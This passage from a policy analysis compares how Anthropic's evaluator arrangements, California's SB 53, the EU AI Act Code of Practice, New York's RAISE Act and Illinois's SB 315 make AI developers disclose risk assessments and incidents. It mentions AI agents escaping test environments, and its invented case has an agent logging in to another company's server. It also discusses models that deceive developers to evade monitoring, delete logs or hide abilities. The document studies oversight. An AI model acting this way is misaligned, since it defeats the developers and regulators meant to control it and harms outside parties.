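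Anthropic describes the pledge as one to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". The word "or" could matter a good deal, because an auditor may check only whether a company followed its own procedures. Anthropic already commissions such a review roughly once a year, which its policy says will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor in the invented case could confirm that the specialists wrote an assessment, the review group made a recommendation and an executive recorded a decision. The company would pass even if two hours was far too short for the tests, whereas an evaluator would be expected to ask whether that was enough time.

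Anthropic presented its work with METR, SecureBio and Accenture as following from both the accord and Amodei's earlier promise. OpenAI's November agreements also give it outside evaluators. The other signatories could do much less and still satisfy a loose reading of the pledge.

### Leaks, trade secrets and dependence

Every outsider with access to a developer's secrets is another target for thieves. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believed that they had not reached any sensitive information in either case. Developers already share the same material with hundreds of employees, so a handful of well-protected evaluators probably adds little risk, which is a better argument for choosing evaluators with good security than for excluding them.

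The argument about trade secrets is harder to dismiss. McCandlish defended the November redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would hurt the company commercially and risk giving others a "roadmap" for going faster. That, he said, would increase the dangers that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

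He is probably right about the roadmap, but the redactions also spare Anthropic from public scrutiny of how fast it is moving while it asks the industry to slow down. Outsiders can't tell how much of the hidden material served each purpose. A second evaluator with the same access could help, because two independent readings of secret evidence are more convincing than one. Government testing institutes would be natural candidates, since they already handle classified information.

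The most serious of these problems is that evaluators depend on the developer. Anthropic chooses which evaluators to invite, subject to the Trust's approval for formal external reviews, and can decline to invite them back. METR does not appear to be short of money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it can't do this kind of work without access. An evaluator that embarrassed a developer might reasonably fear getting less access next time.

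It is somewhat reassuring that METR kept its access after it published the miscounted survey answer, told readers that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and suggested that the company had missed its own warning threshold. But METR also agreed in each of those reviews that the risk was low, so Anthropic never had to choose between accepting an evaluator's verdict and keeping a profitable model on sale. If METR says that a model is too dangerous to use, Anthropic's policy does not oblige the executives to agree. A law can at least stop developers from avoiding scrutiny altogether, and Illinois has tried to do this by making audits compulsory.

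## What must developers tell California under SB 53?

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of internal use, and report certain serious incidents. A developer can meet these requirements without disclosing its reviewers' reasons or that one of them dissented. The law also protects safety staff who take their concerns to the state's attorney general.

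Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

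### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Whether the state must hear about a finding depends largely on the definition of "catastrophic risk". In the full text, available as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the definition has five parts, and a risk must meet all of them:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
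3. Over 50 people are killed or seriously hurt, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. A fall in the value of shares does not count.
4. The harm comes from a single incident.
5. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

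The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute.

In the invented case, specialists could not rule out that a model could break into a well-defended network with no human guidance. That finding fits the part of the definition about unsupervised cyberattacks, but the developer could argue that no single break-in would foreseeably cause $1 billion of damage. If the specialists had concluded that the model made skilled hackers five times faster, the risk would probably fall outside the definition, because people would be directing the attacks. An earlier version of the bill covered models that "assist in a cyberattack".

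Faster AI research is not on the list either. A finding like METR's about the pace of progress at Anthropic would count only if that pace could foreseeably lead to one of the listed harms.

### The report that everyone can read

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Lending a model to METR for testing or using it inside the company therefore does not require a report.

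All frontier developers must publish basic facts about a model, such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. A system card can contain all of this, so the law mainly requires companies that already published detailed cards to keep doing so.

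Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years.

In the invented case, the company could report that its model stole 11 of 40 hidden files and that the company had added safeguards. It would not have to mention the two-hour limit or the specialist's dissent.

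Large developers must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The company sets its own danger thresholds and can change them. If a change is material, the company has 30 days to publish the revised framework with a justification, so outsiders may learn of a relaxed rule a month after staff began to follow it.

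### The confidential summary of internal use

A large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates California's response to disasters, a summary of "any assessment" it has made of the catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use" of its models. These summaries are the main channel for information about models that have not left the company. The developer must send one every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing.

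The law does not list what a summary must contain. In the invented case, the developer could write that it had assessed a new model, found a raised risk of cyberattacks and restricted the model's use. This summary would leave out the score, the time limit, the dissent and the decision to let one research team keep its internet access. Leaving out the research team's exception would be the riskiest, because the law also prohibits misleading statements, and an official reading this summary would probably assume that the restriction applied to everyone.

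The duty covers assessments that the developer has made, but the law does not directly require any. It creates some indirect pressure, because the developer's safety framework must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and the developer must follow that framework. But a developer that promises an assessment only when a model crosses a high threshold will have few to summarise.

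The wording also leaves room for argument about which assessments count. The six specialists in the invented case studied what the model could do, not what might happen if staff used it. Their employer could treat the work as preparation for a release and report it only in the transparency report. If the model were never released, neither the state nor the public would learn about the assessment. An official at Cal OES might well reject that reading, but could do so only after learning that the assessment existed.

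Even a conscientious developer's summary can arrive too late to be useful. Suppose the developer sends summaries on the first day of each quarter, and the specialists finish their assessment on 10 April. The agent logs in to another company's server in late May, but Cal OES doesn't receive the summary until 1 July.

### What happens to the summaries

Cal OES's web page for the reporting portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, lists what developers can submit but not what they have submitted. A large developer that has assessments to report and follows the default schedule should have sent about three summaries by mid-November 2026. The public has no right to check whether it did, because the summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act. Cal OES does not even have to publish how many it has received.

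Few officials will see the summaries of internal use, because Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The section on sharing, reproduced by Counsel Stack, allows Cal OES and the attorney general to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not mention the summaries.

Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers submit, but the law does not require it to review the summaries. The law also gives Cal OES no express power to ask for the full assessment, question the people who wrote it or stop the company from using the model. A finding could therefore reach a handful of officials who have no clear instructions about what to do with it.

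The legislature justified the secrecy by saying that these documents may contain information that could threaten public safety. That is reasonable, since a frank account of how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker. But it does not explain why the few officials with access should receive only a summary.

### Which incidents developers must report

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

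- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as defined above, materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

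A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

In the invented case, nobody was hurt when the agent logged in to another company's server, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The agent's developer would not have to report the incident unless the agent had also deceived the developer. The requirement for actual injury is apparently also why OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face.

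Deception is the only one of the four that does not require anyone to be harmed, so it could in principle provide an early warning. But whether an incident qualifies depends heavily on the developer's judgment. If monitoring software detects a model deleting its own activity logs, the company must decide whether the model was being deceptive or trying to free up disk space, and then whether the incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

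SB 53's 15-day limit resembles the one for drug trials but has a very different trigger. In a drug trial, a comparison between groups of patients can be enough to require a report. Under SB 53, a worrying test result alone does not trigger the 15-day limit. If specialists conclude that a model used by thousands of employees could probably escape the company's control, that conclusion is not an incident, and the developer can wait to report it in the next quarterly summary.

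An incident report need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer would not have to mention that its reviewers had recommended the precaution that would have prevented the incident. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal, so the company whose server the agent entered could file an account. Cal OES may review reports from the public but does not have to.

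From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. There are so few large developers that Cal OES may struggle to give much detail without identifying one of them. If the definition of an incident is as narrow as it looks, there may also be few incidents to report.

Developers might eventually stop sending incident reports to California. Cal OES can designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and a developer may then comply with that instead. That law or document does not have to require reports to California.

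### What the legislature removed

In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, required outside audits and let the attorney general request unredacted safety records. SB 53 left out the prohibition and focused on transparency, and the legislature then narrowed the bill further.

Under the version of SB 53 analysed for a hearing on 16 July 2025, developers would have published redacted assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). By the hearing on 11 September, the bill called for confidential summaries of those assessments instead. The committee wrote in its analysis for that hearing that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". Two groups representing technology companies, the Silicon Valley Leadership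 Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to industry lobbying.

| Subject | Earlier texts, summer 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published, with redactions | Confidential summary to Cal OES |
| Releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk | Developer publishes its reasons, its decision process and the limits of its assessments | No such requirement |
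| Outside evaluators | Developer publishes their access, their independence and any limits on what they may disclose | Developer publishes the extent of their involvement |
| Theft of model weights | Always a critical safety incident | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it damages money or property rights | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, or is another kind of critical safety incident |
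| Recipient of incident reports | Attorney general | Cal OES |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

Some changes weakened the bill, but at least one broadened it. The July text counted only risks of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, and the enacted law lowered that threshold to 50.

The most important loss was probably the duty to explain a risky release. It was the only provision that would have made a developer publicly explain its decision in light of what it found, and it would have applied in exactly the cases where that explanation was hardest to give. The developer would have had to disclose limitations such as the two-hour limit.

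The legislature made two separate changes to the rules on internal use. It made the reports confidential instead of public, which may at least encourage developers to be franker. It also required a summary instead of the full assessment, which reduces how much developers have to disclose. Sending the full assessment to Cal OES in confidence would have met most of the concern about trade secrets and misuse.

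The bill lost its audit requirement at the same stage. Earlier versions, collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required an independent auditor to check each year whether a large developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, then send the attorney general a high-level summary within 30 days.

### Staff who go to the attorney general

The specialist who dissented in the invented case can also take her concerns to the attorney general or a federal authority. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing a "covered employee" for doing this or using a contract to stop her. She needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken this law or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk.

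The second ground is valuable because it doesn't require anyone to have broken a rule. Under SB 53, a specialist could report that her colleagues had followed every procedure and still reached a dangerously wrong conclusion, whereas Anthropic's internal complaints channel covers only breaches. She could also tell the attorney general everything the summary to Cal OES left out.

However, this protection depends on her job. It applies to a covered employee, meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The specialist almost certainly qualifies, but an engineer on the research team that kept its internet access might not. Older Californian law protects all employees who report that their employer has broken the law, so the engineer could safely report that the developer had made a false statement to Cal OES. The engineer would have much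 weaker protection when warning about a danger that broke no rule.

The July text protected employees in general and outside organisations that helped a developer assess or manage catastrophic risk. It would probably have covered METR if it had taken a serious concern to the attorney general, whatever its contract with the developer allowed it to publish. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments that narrowed who was protected. "Illusion" seems too strong to me, since the people who write safety reviews are still protected and usually know the most about them. But an ordinary engineer might be the first to notice something like the agent's misuse of a password.

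Covered employees have fairly strong remedies against retaliation. If an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. An employee who wins can also recover her legal fees.

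Large developers must also let covered employees raise the same concerns anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee every month and share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the employee accuses. At OpenAI, the chair of the safety committee should also learn of alleged breaches this way, because the chair is entitled to whatever the company's directors receive about safety.

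The new whistleblower rules do not protect disclosures to Cal OES. Cal OES holds the summary, but it may therefore never hear from the person best placed to correct it unless the attorney general passes on that person's report. From January 2027, the attorney general must produce an anonymised annual report on what covered employees have reported.

### False statements and penalties

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own framework. Neither rule applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

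A developer that honestly underestimated its model because of the two-hour limit would probably be safe from penalty. It would have a much weaker defence if it told Cal OES that no staff could use the model with an internet connection when an executive had approved an exception for one team. Even a vague summary is therefore somewhat useful, because it commits the company to an account that a whistleblower or a later investigation could contradict.

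A large developer that makes false statements, omits required documents, fails to report incidents or doesn't follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Fines for several violations could add up, but $1 million is a tiny sum for a company like Anthropic or OpenAI. A public finding that a company had lied about safety would probably hurt it more than the fine. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a watchdog group that finds a violation can do little more than publicise it and ask the state to act.

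### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about a month after the law took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the complaint and OpenAI's answer.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company did not have definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The Midas Project argued that the "high" rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. It also argued that OpenAI did not appear to have added them before the release.

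OpenAI answered that these safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the system card. Its tests had not shown long-range autonomy, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on tests it considered reasonable substitutes.

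The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this ability, because an earlier, weaker model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also thought OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous.

I think the Midas Project had the stronger argument about timing. A company that finds an ambiguity in its own safety rule just when the rule becomes inconvenient has an obvious reason to prefer the looser reading. The dispute over autonomy is harder to judge because it depends partly on the opinions of experts inside OpenAI, which outsiders have not seen.

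SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements, so it could protect OpenAI's claim that it had complied, but not a failure to follow the framework, which is a separate violation. If a court decided that the framework did require the safeguards, an honest misreading might reduce the penalty but would not obviously excuse OpenAI.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no public ruling or penalty over the complaint is known. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had the safeguards its framework required (Fortune, 2026).

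The complaint was possible because OpenAI had to publish its framework and system card. Nobody outside the state government could bring a similar complaint about a model that OpenAI used only internally, because the relevant summary would be confidential.

### Registered auditors and a possible wider law

Newsom has since signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chaired the committee that added compulsory audits to SB 53 in July 2025, a requirement that was later removed from the bill.

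Despite the headline, the provisions that CBS News describes mostly cover who may audit and how. They do not require frontier developers to commission an audit of their safety reviews or to send the results to the state. The new register could make such a requirement easier to introduce, because one argument against compulsory audits has been that there are too few qualified auditors.

SB 53 had not changed by May 2026, when Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) still showed only the original enactment of its main disclosure rules. By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The legislature would have to make any change.

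Newsom asked for broader proposals on 18 September 2026, after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that he wanted recommendations by 16 November on placing external safety evaluators at AI companies, having independent experts verify the companies' safety frameworks, requiring a "kill switch", and making companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The recommendations could form the basis of a special session of the legislature.

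Wider incident reporting would probably bring cases like the invented one to the state's attention, because an incident could be reportable even if the agent injured no one. External evaluators might notice the problem before the agent logged in anywhere. But the order, as Jefferson Public Radio described it, did not call for changes to the summaries of internal use, so Cal OES could still receive the same few sentences every three months.

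## What must developers tell regulators in the European Union, New York and Illinois?

A developer that follows the European Union's Code of Practice must send the EU's AI Office an unredacted account of a model's test results, its risks and the reasons for going ahead. The account is due only when the model goes on the market, which can be long after the developer's own staff started using it. New York and Illinois have mostly followed California but set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028.

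### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Under *Article 55* of the Act, developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The article does not specify how many days that allows or what developers should write. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplied those details. The Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act.

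The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta does not appear on the list. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in other ways. Meta therefore has the same legal duty to report serious incidents, but it has not promised to meet the Code's deadlines or to write the report the Code describes.

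### What the AI Office receives

Signatories send the AI Office two main documents. The first is a safety framework, which must describe the company's danger thresholds, the safeguards for each, and when the company expects to have a model beyond the highest threshold reached so far. The company must send the framework and every update, unredacted, within five business days of approving them.

The second is a Model Report on a particular model. Among other things, it must contain:

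- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, and the conditions under which that justification would fail
- an account of how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders influenced the decision
- all test results relevant to the risks, with the methods behind them
- at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the safeguards and their limitations
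- any available reports from outside evaluators
- a general description of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

In the invented case, the AI Office would learn that the model had stolen 11 of 40 hidden files. It should also learn about the two-hour limit, because the developer must describe how it tried to draw out the model's full ability. The random samples could be particularly useful, since the developer can't pick the most flattering ones. An official might notice that the model was still making progress when time ran out, and could ask for many more samples.

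The AI Office might still not learn of a specialist's dissent, because the Code does not require the report to mention it. The developer must describe how staff use the model and how it decided to proceed. That description ought to mention the research team that kept its internet access, but could leave the team out if it is too general. Even so, the AI Office receives far more than Cal OES does in California, and developers may redact the report only if national security law requires it.

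The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim version with its reasons for releasing the model. Either way, the company has already decided to release the model by the time it sends the report. The AI Office does not approve models in advance, but it can intervene afterwards.

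Companies must update a Model Report if something materially undermines their reasons for accepting the risk, such as a near miss or a change in how people use the model. They have a "reasonable" time to complete the update and then five business days to send it. They must also update the reports on their most capable models on the market at least every six months, unless a model hasn't changed, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or is about as safe as a model already known to be safe.

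The public may see much less than regulators, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive information.

### Incident deadlines

The Code sets four deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, depending on the harm:

| What the model helped to cause | Deadline |
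|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

The time runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, or that a link is reasonably likely. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

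In the invented case, the agent logged in to another company's server. If that was a "serious" breach, the developer would have five days to report it, but it could argue that a single login was not serious. California would probably not require a report.

The final report must also analyse the cause, including any safeguards that failed. An honest analysis would be difficult to write without mentioning that an executive had let the research team keep its internet access. The developer can leave this out of an incident report to California.

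### What the AI Office can do with a report

Until August 2026, the AI Office depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, The Decoder reported in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. By then, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access to the model.

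The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. If it suspects from the invented developer's Model Report that two hours was too short, it can begin with an informal "structured dialogue" about the company's testing. If that isn't enough, the Commission can demand documents and further information under the power described in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*.

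The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test the model next if the company's information is insufficient to judge whether it has complied, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The office could repeat the 40 exercises with a ten-hour limit, or appoint independent experts to do so.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the testers ask for the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The European Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that it cannot watch what the testers try.

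If an evaluation raises serious, well-supported concerns, the Commission can request better safeguards. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases it can act before opening formal proceedings, and can keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act.

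Fines take longer, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. They can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

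The AI Office needs skilled people to use these powers well. When the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. Their statement, published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, compared the Office's recruitment unfavourably with that of the UK AI Security Institute, which pays unusually high salaries for a government body. The AI Office can now draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose alerts can prompt it to investigate a model.

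### The first requests, and the questions that followed

The AI Office used its new powers within a month, sending two sets of legally binding requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered the safety and security of models, testing by independent evaluators, and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set, about training data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies.

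On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act required. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

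Those are very basic questions for a regulator that has already received incident reports. One explanation, according to Virkkunen, is that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, stricter deadlines would not help much, because they run from when a company becomes aware of an incident. The companies may also have decided that some incidents were not serious enough to report. Virkkunen said the Commission could open investigations, but that requests for information always come first.

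### The EU's whistleblower channel

When enforcement began, the Commission launched a tool for whistleblowers to report suspected breaches of the Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* adds that the Commission keeps these reports confidential. The people who led the drafting of the Code had asked for a dedicated channel a year earlier, and wanted it to give whistleblowers the same rights as national channels, such as deadlines for a response and clear rules about trade secrets.

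The dissenting specialist could use the tool if the Model Report concealed the two-hour limit. She might also have a case if the report was complete but its conclusion was dangerously wrong, because the Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a poor enough assessment could break that rule. For protection, she would have to rely mainly on the EU's general whistleblower law, because the Code mentions not retaliating against whistleblowers only as one example of a healthy attitude to risk.

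### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The act created an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules. Developers send their reports to that office, whereas the original bill would have sent them to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

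New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. IRMI, an insurance publisher, lists four items that a New York report must contain, and California requires the same four.

Accounts of the law differ on when the 72 hours start. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote a version in which they start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Government Technology says they start when the incident is discovered. The difference could be large, because a company that found the agent's login might spend three weeks deciding whether it qualified as an incident. The new office may be able to settle this in its rules.

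Developers must also register with the office and pay fees towards its costs, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which describes the December 2025 deal. Registration helps the office identify the companies it oversees, but doesn't reveal what their reviewers have found.

Under New York's RAISE Act, the attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports. According to MultiState, the bill's original aims included outside review of a developer's safety plan and protection for employees who raise concerns. The law New York eventually adopted has no audit requirement or whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

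### Illinois and the compulsory audit

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other apart from the fee, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

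The auditor then writes a report on whether the company has substantially complied, explaining each failure and recommending improvements. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the company must also send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* instead describes a duty to provide the report to those two offices on request.

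As Skadden and Latham & Watkins interpret the law, state officials receive a version of the auditor's report that the company has edited, and only the auditor and the company see the full text. Officials would be more likely to spot an excessive redaction if the auditor sent them the original.

The audit is also mainly about compliance. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as an audit of the law's section on safety frameworks. In the invented case, an auditor could probably object to the two-hour limit only if the company's framework promised longer tests. The auditor would be more likely to catch the research team's exception, because comparing the reviewers' recommendation with the executive's decision might show that the executive had no authority to allow it.

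Illinois's other duties are similar to California's. Large developers send the emergency management agency the same kind of summary about internal use, on the same schedule, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). They report critical safety incidents to both the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. This leaves less room for delay than a deadline that starts only when the company formally decides that an incident has occurred.

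The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers Illinois's whistleblower rules stronger than California's, partly because they require an anonymous internal reporting process, but California already requires one too. Employees in Illinois can also use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline, which may be more useful to those who don't trust their company's own process.

### Federal proposals and state laws

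In late 2025, an executive order sought to limit states' power to regulate AI, and states that resisted risked losing federal broadband funding, Government Technology reported. New York finalised its law anyway, and Illinois went further than New York or California. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a lasting override would require Congress or the courts. Congress could replace the state rules with a single national standard, which might be stronger or weaker. The voluntary White House accord neither replaces the state rules nor sets a national standard.

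### One finding under each law

Suppose on 10 April 2028, when all these duties should apply, a developer's specialists conclude that a new model has crossed the company's threshold for dangerous hacking ability. Hundreds of employees already use the model. It has harmed nobody and has not tried to deceive the company. The developer has signed the EU's Code, counts as a large developer in all three states, and sends its quarterly summaries on the first day of each quarter.

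None of the incident deadlines applies, because there has been no incident. What regulators learn therefore depends on the routine reports:

| Law | Who must hear | By when | In what detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, if the model goes on sale on 1 September | AI Office | 1 September, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Test results, methods, samples, safeguards and reasons |
| EU, if the model stays internal | Possibly the AI Office | Disputed | A full Model Report if internal use counts; otherwise perhaps a general description |
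| California | Cal OES | 1 July | A summary with no required contents |
| New York | Probably the new office | Probably 1 July | Probably a similar summary |
| Illinois | Emergency management agency | 1 July | A summary; a later audit checks compliance |

The entry for New York is tentative. New York modelled the final text of its law on California's, so it probably requires the same quarterly summaries. DLA Piper also sees the state laws as an emerging national standard, under which officials receive both incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk.

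The EU's position on internal use is less clear. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company can place a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. On this reading, a Model Report could be due as soon as staff start using such a model for everyday work.

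However, the Act does not cover models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. A developer that uses a model only to help write training code in San Francisco could reasonably call that research. Its argument would be weaker if its European staff used the model to answer customers' emails.

Even if the developer won that argument, the AI Office might learn something indirectly. If the developer already sells an older model in Europe, it must describe in general terms in its six-monthly update how more advanced models may differ. An official who noticed a reference to much stronger hacking ability could ask about the developer's internal tests.

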